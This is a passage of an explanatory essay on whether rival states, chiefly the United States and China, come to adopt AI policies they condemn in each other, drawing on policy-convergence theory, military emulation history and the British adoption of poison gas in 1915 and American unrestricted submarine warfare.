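# Do rival states adopt the AI practices they condemn in each other?

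## What convergence between rivals means and how to tell copying from coincidence

Rival states often accuse each other of misusing artificial intelligence (AI), and some end up with practices that resemble the ones they objected to. The United States and China are the main case because they have the two strongest AI industries and regularly criticise each other. The evidence on Russia, Ukraine and Iran is thinner and mostly concerns drones and other weapons. In each case, the questions are whether the rivals' practices have grown more alike and, if so, whether one state copied the other or both developed them independently.

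On 23 July 2025 the Trump administration published a national AI strategy, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). One item orders new purchasing rules under which the government would buy language models only from developers whose systems are free of "top-down ideological bias". The next orders a government testing body to examine Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points. The Chinese government vets models for agreement with "core socialist values" before companies may release them, according to *The AI Action Plans*, a comparison on the American law and national security website Just Security. Both governments now take an official interest in the political opinions of chatbots, though the American rule covers only what the government buys. This limited likeness is not enough to show whether Washington got the idea from Beijing.

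### Convergence, emulation, condemnation

Knill (2005), in *Cross-national policy convergence*, defines convergence as any increase in the similarity of a policy across countries over a given period, whatever the cause. Two states that have always done the same thing are therefore not converging. One possible cause is emulation, in which a state deliberately copies a practice because a rival has it. Some political scientists use "emulation" more narrowly, for copying out of a wish to conform. Condemnation is an official public statement, such as one from a foreign ministry, that a rival's practice is wrong or dangerous, so a newspaper column does not count.

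Whether rivals appear to converge depends on what is compared. Holzinger and Knill (2005), in *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence*, compare the policies governments adopt, not their effects, and warn that adopting a programme is a poor predictor of carrying it out. Sociologists call the gap between an organisation's stated rules and its conduct organisational decoupling.

The best-known account of why organisations grow alike is *The iron cage revisited*, a 1983 article by the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell (reprinted 2000). They argue that people in the same field who rationally try to change their organisations paradoxically make them more similar. DiMaggio and Powell call this institutional isomorphism, roughly "sameness of shape", and describe three processes behind it.

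Coercive isomorphism comes from dependence. A charity that relies on government grants will keep its books the way the ministry wants. Mimetic isomorphism comes from uncertainty. Managers who do not understand a new technology, or are unsure what they want from it, imitate an organisation that seems to be doing well. Normative isomorphism comes from the professions. Engineers who took the same degrees and move between the same employers bring the same idea of good practice to each job.

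DiMaggio and Powell wrote about organisations, and some of their three processes fit rival states better than others. Neither the United States nor China depends on the other as a charity depends on its funder, so coercion between them mostly takes the form of threats. Imitation under uncertainty fits much better, because no government yet knows how much AI will benefit its army or economy.

### Five ways for rivals to become alike

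Holzinger and Knill give the example of people who all open their umbrellas in a rainstorm because it is raining, not because they are copying one another. Similarly, if software can sort satellite photographs faster than analysts can, two air forces may buy such software for that reason, without copying each other.

Outright copying is the opposite case, in which a state takes the rival's practice as its model. Matching under threat falls between the two, because the state is responding to the rival's practice as a danger. Political scientists call it a security dilemma when steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe and respond in kind. A state may build drones because its neighbour has them and still design every part itself. Whether it can match its neighbour depends on its adoption capacity, meaning the money it can raise and the organisational change it can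 make.

Policies can also converge through shared experts. Holzinger and Knill describe networks of specialists who hold the same beliefs about ends and means and the same standards for testing knowledge, and who work out a common solution that each takes home. The last route is competition for markets, in which governments that court the same foreign customers adjust their policies to each other, much as neighbouring countries adjust their tax rates to keep investors.

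Holzinger and Knill also list two causes of convergence that don't do much to explain the American and Chinese case. One is a stronger state imposing its policy on a weaker one, and the other is a treaty obliging its members to adopt the same rules. They don't fit well because neither power can dictate policy to the other, and no treaty binds them to common AI rules.

These routes mix in practice, and both rivals may also have borrowed from a third country. Gilardi (2012), in *Methods for the analysis of policy interdependence*, traces this difficulty to 1889, when Francis Galton objected to a comparison of customs across many societies. Galton pointed out that if all the societies had taken a custom from one source, the anthropologist had counted a single observation many times.

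### Four tests for copying

In 1997 the political scientist Colin Bennett proposed four conditions for showing that a policy had passed from one country to another, which Newmark (2002) lists in *An Integrated Approach to Policy Transfer and Diffusion*. The researcher has to show that neither peculiar domestic factors nor similar modernising forces at work separately in each country explain the policy, that policymakers knew of the foreign example, and that they used it in their debates at home. These conditions can be used to test whether one rival copied another.

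1. Which side came first? Only the later side can have copied. Passing this test proves little, since most things that come second are not copies.
2. Is the later side on record as having studied the earlier one? Newmark retells a study of British welfare-to-work policy in the 1980s, where the record is excellent: British officials travelled to the United States to look at the American schemes, and members of Parliament cited a BBC documentary about them. Rivals leave a fainter trail. A government that has condemned a practice has little reason to credit the rival for it.
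3. Does the likeness extend to details that nothing required? All umbrellas have roughly the same shape because of the rain. If two of them have the same misprint on the handle, the weather cannot be the reason. The test is weaker in the other direction, because borrowers alter what they borrow. Of the American communities that took up DARE, a drug-education programme from Los Angeles, 42 percent changed it to suit themselves.
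4. Would the later side probably have acted anyway? Evidence can come from what that state was doing before the rival moved, from what its previous government wanted, and from countries that have no such rival and did the same thing.

The third test gives the best positive evidence. The fourth is the hardest to run, but it determines how much the rival mattered. A state may well copy the form of a practice from its rival when it would have adopted something similar anyway, in which case the rival shaped the details but had little to do with the decision. Newmark cautions that because it is so hard to prove that policymakers used foreign knowledge, a researcher who demands proof will reject some real cases of copying.

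It also helps to know which state changed. Suppose two states are scored from 0 to 10 on how strictly they regulate AI, and state A starts at 2 and state B at 6.

| | State A | State B | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| A moves towards B | 5 | 6 | 5.5 | 1 |
| Both move to the middle | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Both tighten equally | 4 | 8 | 6 | 4 |

Holzinger and Knill measure the degree of convergence by the fall in the standard deviation, which for two states is half the gap between them. It drops from 2 to 0.5 whether A moves towards B or both move to the middle. The average distinguishes these cases because it rises if only A moves and stays the same if the two meet halfway. Copying by A should therefore narrow the gap and raise the average. If both states tighten equally, they don't converge, although anyone who watched only A would see it approach B's old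 position. Holzinger and Knill point out that the method works only for policies that come in degrees. People may also disagree about which end of the scale is the good one.

### The American and Chinese action plans of July 2025

Three days after the American strategy appeared, the World AI Conference in Shanghai published a Chinese counterpart, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). The American strategy opens with a race for "global dominance" and assigns tasks to named agencies, while the Chinese plan makes thirteen general appeals to all countries, with the United Nations as the main channel, and names no rival. Just Security treats the Chinese plan more as a sign of where policy is heading than as a set of orders.

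Just Security nonetheless found three similarities, and calls the convergence new. Both governments want to speed up the use of AI across their own economies, the United States through sandboxes, where companies can try out tools under lighter rules, and China through "AI Plus", a campaign to bring AI into industry, health care and farming. Both want to spread their AI abroad with government help, and both back open models, which developers publish for anyone to download and run. Both treat safety as a real concern but rank it below growth.

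How alike the plans look depends on how closely one reads them. *Dueling Strategies for Global AI Leadership*, a second comparison on Just Security, focuses on the differences. The Americans want to remove environmental and other regulation, while the Chinese call for sustainable AI and common standards. Mok (2025), in *The US Aims to Win the AI Race*, also saw two diverging paths.

The dates rule out the possibility that Beijing wrote its plan in reply to the American one, which came out only three days earlier. ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), a notice from the American standards institute, describes the Chinese plan as building on an initiative that President Xi Jinping announced in October 2023. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that several Chinese government departments issued a further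 plan in July 2026, for cooperation on data, computing power and open-source AI. The 2025 plan looks like one step in a Chinese series.

Copying in the other direction is at least possible. The Diplomat's *In Some Ways, Trump's New AI Action Plan Actually Looks Familiar* (2025) traces several American priorities to China's national AI plan, published eight years earlier, in 2017. These include control of the whole supply chain and a push to get AI into every sector. The article calls the American turn to industrial policy a page from China's playbook. The evidence that American officials studied China's plan is mixed. The full American text, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), orders regular assessments of how far rivals' militaries and intelligence services have adopted AI, and complains that China built out its power grid while American capacity stagnated. These passages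 show a government measuring itself against a competitor, but they don't show that anyone in Washington used the 2017 plan as a template.

The case for copying is weak on details. The Diplomat notes that the American strategy covers three of the four inputs that Chinese planners name (data, algorithms and computing power) and avoids the fourth, talent. But anyone who wants to build AI needs those three. The closest thing to an unnecessary shared detail is stylistic. The American text repeatedly mentions President Trump's vision and achievements, much as Chinese plans cite Xi. This probably means very little, since administrations have plenty of their own reasons to praise the president.

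Washington might have acted anyway. The Diplomat finds much of the same industrial policy in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, including support for data centres on federal land. An administration with quite different politics had therefore already adopted much of it. China may still have influenced US policy, because Biden's officials were also competing with China, but the earlier order makes the 2017 plan an unlikely source for the 2025 plan in particular.

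American support for open models is the strongest candidate for a reaction to China. The Diplomat reads it as a response to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with a low-cost, capable open model. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) found the support unexpected, since some officials feared that China was benefiting from knowledge that Americans shared. The Diplomat adds that any other president would probably have done the same, but that comparison doesn't show what Washington would have done without DeepSeek. The Biden years offer better evidence. *The White House's plan for open models*, from the AI newsletter Interconnects, recalls a favourable government report on open models from that period, and Just Security says that the Biden administration's review judged restrictions premature. Washington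 had therefore already decided to tolerate open models, and in 2025 it began to promote them.

The administration wrote that it promotes open models because they could become global standards and so have "geostrategic value". On exports, in the version that AGORA reproduces, it warned that countries which cannot get American AI will turn to America's rivals. This is the route through shared buyers. China's rise in open models gave Washington a reason to compete, and competing for the same customers with the same kind of product is enough to make two policies look alike.

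Safety follows another pattern. Just Security describes the two countries as moving in opposite directions from different starting points to roughly the same place. In January 2025 the Trump administration revoked Biden's order, which had required developers of large, high-risk models to test them and report to the government. Meanwhile, discussion of the risks of advanced models slowly increased in Chinese policy documents. In the table's terms this is a move to the middle, but an incomplete one, because Just Security judges American safety institutions to be so much more mature that the two sides remain far apart.

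Copying is a poor explanation for two states swapping positions. Just Security suggests that neither government wants strong safety rules that its competitors might ignore, which would mean that each is responding to pressure from its rival. There is some support for this in the American case, where the administration linked removing regulatory barriers to the need to innovate faster than competitors. The Chinese plan contains no such argument. The change of president also accounts for much of the American shift, and the revocation came six months before either plan was published.

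## Why a threatened or uncertain state copies its rival

Rival states copied each other long before AI. After Napoleon defeated Prussia in 1806, the Prussians borrowed heavily from the French army, and after Prussia defeated France in 1870–71 the French borrowed from the Prussians. Political scientists have two main explanations. A state copies its rival because the rival's advantage puts it in danger, or because it doesn't know what works and its rival seems to know.

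### Copying under threat

In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz made the best-known version of the argument that danger leads states to copy their rivals. He compared states to firms in a market. If one firm finds a cheaper way to make its product, the others have to follow or lose their customers. Similarly, states have no authority above them to protect them, so one that ignores a better way of fighting may lose a war. States therefore tend to adopt the military methods of the most successful among them, and they grow more alike without anyone intending it. Taliaferro (2006) writes in *State building for future wars* that, according to the theory, states that fail to balance against their rivals and emulate them risk elimination.

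Copying is the last of several steps, and a state can stop at any of them. If a rival builds an army that can mobilise in weeks when everyone else needs months, the state has to notice this and then judge how much danger it is in. *新精英集团、制度能力与国家的军事效仿行为*, a Chinese academic article on military emulation, describes Colin Elman's study of that judgement in the American and Soviet tank forces between the world wars. Elman concluded that a state's response depends on the threat and opportunity the new practice presents, how good the state's information is, and how likely and how intense a war would be. He also found that Waltz's explanation and one based on the habits of military organisations each accounted for only part of what happened, though Waltz's did better. A state that decides the danger is serious then weighs copying against its other options, and if it copies, it still has to make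 the copy work.

In the most detailed historical test, *Neorealism, States, and the Modern Mass Army*, Resende-Santos (2007) used archives to study why Argentina, Brazil and Chile rebuilt their armies on European lines around 1900. He treats copying as a way to balance against an outside threat. He expects states to choose proven models, and to copy faster and more thoroughly as competition intensifies.

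Chile began before its neighbours, importing the whole Prussian military system between 1885 and 1914, including its weapons, conscription, officer training and general staff (the officers who plan campaigns in peacetime), according to Resende-Santos in *Military Emulation in Chile, 1885–1914* (2007). Its neighbours now faced a much stronger army. Argentina nevertheless kept its old army for about a decade, though not for lack of money. Its economy grew by roughly 5 percent a year between 1870 and 1914, and it was one of the richest countries in the world. In 1896, as the country prepared to match its neighbours, the war minister warned that nations could no longer improvise armies as they had in the past, according to Resende-Santos in *Military Emulation in Argentina, 1895–1930* (2007).

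Argentina's delay is evidence of what a state would have done without its rival. Argentina could have afforded a modern army in 1885 but didn't build one, which suggests that prosperity and the ideas of the time were not enough, and that Chile's new strength made the difference. A reviewer quoted in Far Outliers' *Prussianizing Latin American Armies* (2009) says Resende-Santos's main achievement is showing how much each of the three countries was reacting to threats it perceived from the other two.

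However, the South American states copied Prussia rather than the neighbours they feared. The same reviewer attributes this choice to Prussia's victory over France, whose army the world had admired until then. Fear of a neighbour explains when the South Americans acted, but not which army they copied. Armies that feared each other therefore became alike by borrowing from the same third country, which is the difficulty Galton raised in 1889. An American and a Chinese AI practice could match for the same reason, and the common source might even be a private company, since companies do much of the work on AI.

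### What a state does when copying costs too much

Taliaferro points out that states often copy late, unevenly or not at all, and that a vulnerable state may answer a rival's practice with an innovation of its own. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz tries to predict which states will copy. Under his theory of adoption capacity, a state is likely to copy an innovation if it can manage both the expense and the reorganisation required. A state that can't may instead counter the innovation, form alliances or shift towards neutrality, according to a summary of the book in the Emirati military magazine Al Jundi.

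In an invented example of how the two requirements work, a state can spare 10 units of money and absorb organisational change up to 4 on a scale of 10. Its rival has four capabilities that it lacks.

| Rival's capability | Money needed | Change needed | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that sorts drone footage | 2 | 2 | Copy it |
| Nuclear weapons | 18 | 3 | Ally with a nuclear power |
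| Drone swarms in place of piloted aircraft | 6 | 8 | Buy some, reorganise little |
| Aircraft carriers used as floating airfields | 30 | 9 | Counter with submarines and missiles |

If the state's spare money doubles to 20, it can build nuclear weapons. It could always afford drone swarms, but it still can't use them well, because its air force would have to give up the aircraft and careers that gave its senior officers their standing. A rich state can therefore lag behind a poorer one in using them.

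The figures are made up, but the pattern matches Horowitz's cases. Many states that could have built nuclear weapons chose American protection and accepted the obligations of an alliance. Aircraft carriers were so expensive and hard to operate that most naval powers gave up competing, sided with the United States, or looked for cheaper ways to sink carriers.

These alternatives generally leave rivals less alike. If one navy builds carriers and the other builds missiles to destroy them, both are responding to the same competition, but their fleets look different. A threat makes rivals similar only when the threatened state responds in kind, and Waltz's argument is easy to overstate on this point. Horowitz (2018) says in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that Waltz first expected armies to copy quickly and that later research found the process far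 more complicated.

A state can also commit to copying a rival and still fail. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare but never did. Britain invented the carrier in 1918, but its navy was so attached to battleships that it valued carrier aircraft mainly for spotting the battleships' targets. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, worked out how to use carriers effectively.

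Horowitz then applies the theory to AI, which he compares to electricity or the combustion engine because it has uses in almost every kind of equipment. Some features of AI make it easy to copy. A finished model is software, and running it takes far less computing power than training it. Companies also have their own reasons to spread the technology, much as merchants' demand for fast shipping led to railways that could also move armies. But training the most capable systems takes expensive hardware, and uses that come only from military research are hard for outsiders to imitate.

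In 2018 Horowitz left open which set of features would matter more, but he expected armies to adopt AI most readily where they do not have to reorganise. His example is Project Maven, an American programme that uses software to analyse drone video and threatens no officer's career. By his reasoning, rivals should become alike soonest in military work that closely resembles commercial work, such as image recognition, and much later in how they organise their forces.

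### When civilian AI looks like a weapon

A state may feel threatened by a rival that only wants to protect itself. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, Waltz attributes this problem, which he calls the security dilemma after John Herz, to states having to provide for their own safety. When a rival responds to one state's defensive measures, that state takes the response as proof that it was right to worry.

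Suppose one state builds AI software to detect incoming missiles sooner. Its rival can't be sure that the same software won't help plan a first strike, so it builds its own. The first state then sees its rival investing heavily in military AI and speeds up its own work. Both end up with similar systems and a worse opinion of each other, though neither wanted to attack or needed to copy the other's code.

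The dilemma is worse if outsiders can't tell military equipment from civilian equipment. In *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, a master's thesis at Oxford, Kot (2025) calls the ease of telling them apart dual-use distinguishability. Earlier writers mostly looked for it in the technology itself, but Kot argues that it also depends on the country that owns the technology. He says foreigners look at how far private companies have to serve the state's aims, because a company that can't refuse the government can't refuse the army either. They also look at how closely the civilian and military industries work together, because closer ties make a civilian advance more likely to reach the armed forces.

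A chatbot company might therefore look harmless in one country and dangerous in another while selling the same product. Kot's evidence is the history of American export controls on China. Since the 1990s the United States had allowed exports of dual-use goods to civilian buyers in China and refused exports that would directly and significantly strengthen the Chinese military. This policy worked only as long as officials could tell civilian buyers from military ones. Kot argues that this became harder as the Chinese state drew closer to business and the military to civilian industry, especially under Xi Jinping. Washington increasingly restricted whole categories of technology for the entire country instead of judging each buyer. On 7 October 2022 it sharply limited China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them.

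One analyst whom Kot quotes thought instead that the controls were meant to keep China from becoming an advanced economic peer, and that military concerns could not justify damage on that scale. American officials denied this. Janet Yellen, then Treasury secretary, said in 2023 that the controls were not designed to stifle China's modernisation. If the analyst is right, Washington used the difficulty of telling Chinese companies from the army to justify a policy it wanted anyway. Kot strengthens his case by tracing the policy back over three decades, which shows that American worries about telling the two apart are older than the contest over AI. But he studies one country's view of one rival, and he acknowledges that this limits what he can claim. Comparing China with a friendly state whose companies are just as close to its army would help separate suspicion of a political system from fear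 of a competitor.

Kot's argument explains a refusal to sell rather than copying, but it matters for convergence because the same reasoning can apply to both states. Kot examines only how Americans see China, but if he is right about what makes outsiders nervous, every American AI company that takes on military work should make American civilian AI look more threatening to Beijing. Each government could then cite the other's ties between companies and armed forces as a reason to strengthen its own. A state could start this process without planning any military use of the technology, because the argument requires only that the other state's officials can't rule one out.

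### Copying under uncertainty

A state in no particular danger may also copy others because it is unsure what to do, which DiMaggio and Powell call mimetic isomorphism. A threatened state would respond to whatever endangers it and care whether its response works, whereas an uncertain state would copy whoever seems to be doing well, enemy or not, and might copy things that do it no good. Horowitz cites Theo Farrell's research on the Irish army after independence as an example of armed forces imitating the form of more powerful ones even against their own interest.

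In *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?*, Min, Zhao and colleagues (2023) looked for this kind of imitation in Chinese AI. They used 712,878 AI papers from 2000 to 2019, drawn from DBLP, a large online index of computer science publications. They compared papers whose authors all had addresses in China with papers whose authors all had addresses in the United States, looking at the number of papers, research partnerships, quality and subject matter. They also checked the growth in output against the dates of government policies.

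The test of subject matter bears most directly on imitation. Min and colleagues measured how much the keywords of American and Chinese papers overlapped using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of keywords both groups use divided by the number that either uses. For the American papers of a given year, they then looked for the year in which Chinese papers were most similar. The American papers of 2007 most closely matched the Chinese papers of 2016, a lag of nine years.

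From 2000 to 2009 the lag averaged 5.6 years. It then shrank and disappeared in 2018, which Min and colleagues take as a sign that China had stopped following and might now be on an independent path. But the data end in 2019, which limits the lag the method can find. It can match American papers from 2018 only with Chinese papers from 2018 or 2019, so the longest possible lag for 2018 is one year.

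| Year of the American papers | Lag found (years) | Longest lag the data allow (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 9 | 12 |
| 2010 | 5 | 9 |
| 2015 | 1 | 4 |
| 2018 | 0 | 1 |

The 2018 result is therefore weak evidence that the gap had closed. The 2010 and 2015 results are stronger, because those lags are well below the maximum the data would allow. China was almost certainly catching up, but the exact date it drew level is uncertain.

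Other measures show the same trend. All-Chinese papers outnumbered all-American ones from 2014. Min and colleagues also compared each country's share of the most-cited fifth of papers with the share expected from its output, where a score of 1 means the two are equal. China's score rose from about 0.5 to nearly 1, while the United States almost always stayed above 1.5. China's research partners became more varied too, as America's already were.

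It is harder to say whether any of this is imitation. Min and colleagues infer it from the growing similarity, but that similarity could have other causes. Chinese and American researchers read the same freely available papers and can download the same code. Many Chinese researchers trained abroad, and China brought home more than 1,600 AI specialists through its recruitment programmes, according to a 2019 press report that the study cites. That looks more like DiMaggio and Powell's account of shared professions than like a country copying a leader because it is unsure what to do. The study also has no third country for comparison. If French or Korean papers trailed American ones by about as much, the lag would reflect a worldwide field centred on the United States and would be weak evidence about rivalry.

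In addition, thousands of individual researchers chose the topics, whereas emulation here means something a state does. Government policy is a closer test, and the results there are mixed. The United States published a national plan for AI research in 2016, and China published its national AI plan in 2017. Both put research first and called for training more specialists and setting technical standards. Min and colleagues describe Chinese policy as lagging behind American policy and imitating it, but elsewhere in the same study they say it is difficult to conclude that there was direct imitation. They also could not show that policy drove the growth in Chinese research. China had overtaken the United States in the number of papers three years before its plan came out.

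### Where the pressure to copy gives out

A state may want to copy another but lack the people to do it. Laksmana (2019), in *Imitation Game*, compared Indonesia's armed forces during the Cold War with Japan's between 1868 and 1912. Thousands of Indonesian officers trained with the Americans, yet the Indonesian military never became very American. Only about 16 percent of 677 army generals had any American education or training, and that background made no significant difference to how successfully an officer's career ended. In Japan, roughly half of 684 generals and admirals had a background in Western studies, and they were more likely than the others to retire at the highest ranks.

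Part of the difference was that Washington trained Indonesians mainly to counter communism, while Japan hired its foreign instructors on commercial contracts and could decide what to take from them. Laksmana also stresses that foreign ideas took hold where the officers who had learned them rose to positions in which they could use them. An army that sends officers on AI courses and then promotes only those who stayed with their regiments is likely to repeat Indonesia's experience.

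Waltz, unlike some who use his theory, held that a theory of international politics describes the pressures states face but does not predict each state's foreign policy. Two states under equal pressure may respond differently because they want different things. Some analysts, including Kyle Chan and Gregory Kulacki, argue that China and the United States are pursuing different goals in AI. If they are right, neither country has much reason to copy the other's approach.

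The official strategies give this view some support. Of the American and Chinese plans of July 2025, only the American one is framed as a race. Min and colleagues found that the two countries' first national plans already differed. The American plan of 2016 concentrated on particular lines of research, while the Chinese plan of 2017 tried to lay out an entire industry.

China's 2017 plan also set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and Horowitz quotes its intention to "build China's first mover advantage". The two governments may describe leadership differently, and a document written for foreign readers, like the Chinese plan of 2025, is weak evidence of what Chinese planners want.

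The two arguments are also partly about different things, since Chan and Kulacki's claim is about goals and convergence is about practices. A state that wants AI mainly to make its factories more productive may still buy the same chips, release the same kind of open model and sort satellite images with the same kind of software as a state that wants military supremacy. Different goals make convergence less likely where a practice serves only one of them, but do little to prevent it where both countries need the same tool.

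The threat mechanism can work even if the two states' goals differ. Kot describes the contest as partly one of perception and misperception, in which each side judges the other's ambitions and its ability to organise society behind them. If American officials believe that China is racing for dominance, they will act on that belief, and Beijing will have to deal with the resulting export controls whatever its original goals were. The argument that the two governments want different things could therefore be right at first and become less accurate as each reacts to the other. It should hold best in domestic matters, where neither can do the other much harm, and worst in military ones, where misjudging the other side's intentions could mean losing a war.

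## What condemnation does when a state adopts the thing it condemns

Public accusations help harden officials' beliefs about a rival's ambitions. Several governments have adopted practices they had called barbarous in a rival, usually without withdrawing the accusation, even though such accusations might be expected to make adoption harder.

An official who accuses a rival of breaking a rule also tells people at home that the rival no longer feels bound by it. Obeying the rule then looks like a handicap, and matching the rival looks like self-defence. If the government then adopts the practice, it rarely admits to copying and instead calls its own version retaliation, defence or a more responsible form of the practice. This lets it keep condemning the rival for starting the practice or using it cruelly. Britain did all of this in about six months in 1915, and its ministers and generals left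 good records.

### Poison gas in 1915

On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres in Belgium released 150 tonnes of chlorine and let it drift towards the French lines (Jones 2015, *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War*). Two days later, the German officer Rudolf Binding predicted in his diary that "the entire world will rage about it first and then imitate us".

Germany had promised in the Hague Declaration of 1899 not to use projectiles whose only purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. Its troops at Ypres released the gas from cylinders, which are not projectiles. *Preparing for Poison Warfare* (Schmidt, 2017) traces the British reaction through government archives. Within a day of the attack, Sir John French, who commanded the British army in France, asked London for "similar means of the most effective kind". Lord Kitchener, the war minister, replied that gas was against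 the rules of war and that he had to consult the government "before we fall to the level of the degraded Germans". He also sent two scientists to France, who identified the gas as chlorine. When one of them reported back, Kitchener told him to "do his damnedest" to make retaliation possible.

On 26 April the prime minister, Herbert Asquith, privately told the king that the Germans had perhaps not broken the letter of the declaration, because they had released the gas from cylinders. Two days later Kitchener publicly reminded the House of Lords that Germany had signed it, according to a newspaper report of the time, *Asphyxiating Gases*. On 4 May a junior war minister, Harold Tennant, told the Commons that the government was considering "similar expedients", as the Evening Post reported in *Use of Asphyxiating Gases* (1915).

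In a speech to Parliament on 18 May, recorded in Hansard (1915), Kitchener called the German gas attack "diabolical" and, in the same passage, announced that British troops would need "the employment of similar methods". He blamed the enemy for introducing the practice. Hansard also records that an MP asked Tennant that day whether any convention forbade gas that did not come from a projectile. Tennant conceded that the wording covered only projectiles, but said the ban was obviously aimed at the gas and not at the means of spreading it. Ministers thus rejected the German excuse that the gas had come from cylinders, while the army prepared to use cylinders itself.

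There was also some interest in using a less cruel gas. According to Hansard, the MP Sir William Byles asked in June whether the army had adopted, as a reprisal, a disabling gas that was "not cruel or inhuman in its effects". Tennant declined to give details. The British released chlorine when they attacked at Loos on 25 September.

The vocabulary changed in French's dispatches, which were printed in the government's official journal, The London Gazette (1915). In the one published in July, he accused the Germans of a "cynical and barbarous disregard" for the customs of civilised war. In November he wrote that the enemy had "compelled" him to resort to similar methods. He described the Loos attack as a reprisal and said it had met with "marked success". Schmidt considers the attack largely a failure. The wind blew some of the gas back, and in the first three days it injured more than 2,600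 British soldiers and killed seven.

"Reprisal" was more than a euphemism, since lawyers of the time accepted that a state could break a rule to force an enemy back into obeying it. But Britain's use of gas doesn't look like a temporary measure meant to end when the other side stopped. In 1916 Britain set up a large research station at Porton Down in southern England, and its troops launched about 150 of the war's roughly 220 gas cloud attacks. That figure overstates Britain's share of the gas war as a whole, which both sides fought mostly with artillery. Britain relied more on clouds because it was short of shells and the wind on the Western Front usually blew towards the Germans.

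The German attack probably decided when Britain turned to lethal gas and what form it took, although British interest in chemical weapons was older. The British studied what the Germans had done before acting themselves, and they used the same gas in the same kind of container. This similarity is weaker evidence of copying than it seems, because chlorine was easy to obtain and cylinders saved shells. Britain might also have used some kind of gas without the German example. Jones notes that Germany, France and Britain had all researched chemical weapons before the war, and Arming All Sides' *Poison Gas*, a timeline by a campaign group, lists British trials of tear-gas shells in 1913–14.

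### Why the condemnation can continue

The best-known explanation of how organisations live with such contradictions comes from the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977). In *Institutionalized Organizations*, they argue that many organisations keep rules, departments and plans that have little to do with their daily work because these structures earn public approval, which brings money and a better chance of survival. A hospital or school that lacks the expected departments looks negligent, whether or not the departments help anyone.

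The structure an organisation is expected to have often interferes with its work, and close inspection would expose the conflict. Organisations therefore decouple the structure from the work by leaving practical decisions to professionals, setting vague goals and not collecting awkward data. Hospitals, in Meyer and Rowan's example, try to ignore their cure rates. This doesn't require anyone to lie, because staff and outsiders generally assume that everyone is acting in good faith.

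Porton Down after the First World War fits this account well. Public opinion had turned against gas, and in June 1920 Winston Churchill told the Commons that the government would keep the station open until the League of Nations had decided its position on chemical warfare. According to Schmidt, the Cabinet had secretly agreed the month before to speed up the research. The committee advising it had concluded that nobody could separate defensive from offensive research. The government later sent some of the work, including offensive work, to laboratories overseas, partly to keep it out of public view.

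Meyer and Rowan observed that organisations in the same industry tend to look alike on paper but differ in what they do. States that condemn a practice and then adopt it show the reverse, as their official positions stay far apart while their conduct becomes more alike. Comparing only British and German statements about gas in 1915 would miss this convergence.

Krasner (2001), in *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, applied the idea of decoupling to foreign policy and called it "organized hypocrisy". He studied the principle that states should not interfere in each other's affairs, which rulers have regularly endorsed and regularly broken. Officials can do what the rules require of someone in their position, or do what will bring the result they want. Krasner argues that in international politics they usually pursue the result. He calls the temptation to break the rules "irresistible"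 for leaders, because no higher authority enforces the rules and leaders have to satisfy audiences at home and abroad that hold different values.

Henry Farrell and Martha Finnemore, two political scientists, argued in 2013 that hypocrisy had been a source of American power. In an interview published as DW's *US policy shift needed* (2013), Farrell said it let the United States promote a set of rules abroad while breaking them. In a passage of their article reproduced in Crooked Timber's *Hypocrisy (Is The Greatest Luxury)* (2013), they add that it worked because it was mostly sincere, since few American politicians noticed the gap between the rules and American conduct. Allies often noticed but found it convenient to keep quiet.

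By their account, leaks made this silence harder to keep. In Good Authority's *The U.S. is losing its hypocrisy advantage*, Farrell gives the example of Brazil, whose government probably suspected that American agencies were spying on it. After Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, leaked documents proving it, Brazil's president could no longer pretend not to know, and she cancelled a state visit to Washington that she had wanted to make.

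Washington condemned Chinese hackers for stealing commercial secrets while its own agencies hacked military and security targets. A critic quoted in Crooked Timber's *More on US hypocrisy* argued that if these are different activities, this part of the hypocrisy charge is undeserved. A fair way to judge such a distinction is to ask whether the government would accept it from its rival. In 1915 the British refused to accept that releasing gas from cylinders differed from firing it in projectiles. They did accept a distinction between using gas first and using it in reply, and they kept to it in the next war.

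### Submarines in 1917 and 1941

Germany announced on 31 January 1917 that its submarines would sink merchant ships without warning in the waters around Britain and France. It had earlier justified such attacks as retaliation for the British naval blockade. On 2 April President Woodrow Wilson asked Congress to declare war and called the campaign "a warfare against mankind". In the 1930s the United States, Britain, Germany and Japan all accepted a rule that a submarine must put the people on board a merchant ship in a place of safety before sinking it, unless the ship resisted or refused to stop.

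President Franklin Roosevelt appealed to that rule in a broadcast on 11 September 1941. He complained that a German submarine had sunk an American freighter, the *Robin Moor*, and left its passengers and crew in open boats far from land. Less than three months later, within hours of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, the chief of naval operations ordered American forces to "execute unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan". American submarines sank more than half of the merchant tonnage Japan lost in the war.

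Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded in the Pacific, later justified the order as retaliation for the Japanese attacks on American bases and ships that day. However, Joel Holwitt's *Execute against Japan* (2009) shows that naval leaders had been preparing the policy for months before Pearl Harbor. The Americans were retaliating, since Japan had struck first, but this doesn't explain why they chose this method. Japan was an island state that depended on imported oil and food, and any navy with enough submarines would have seen the advantage of attacking its shipping. Germany had already shown what submarines could do to such a country, so the Americans were probably both responding to the same facts as the Germans and learning from their example.

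After the war, the change of policy weakened the Allies' case against the German admiral Karl Dönitz. During his trial at Nuremberg, his lawyer obtained written answers from Nimitz confirming that American submarines had sunk ships without warning since the first day of the war with Japan. The judges found that Dönitz had broken the rules of submarine warfare but, citing British and American conduct, did not base his sentence on those breaches.

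### Interrogation methods from the Korean War

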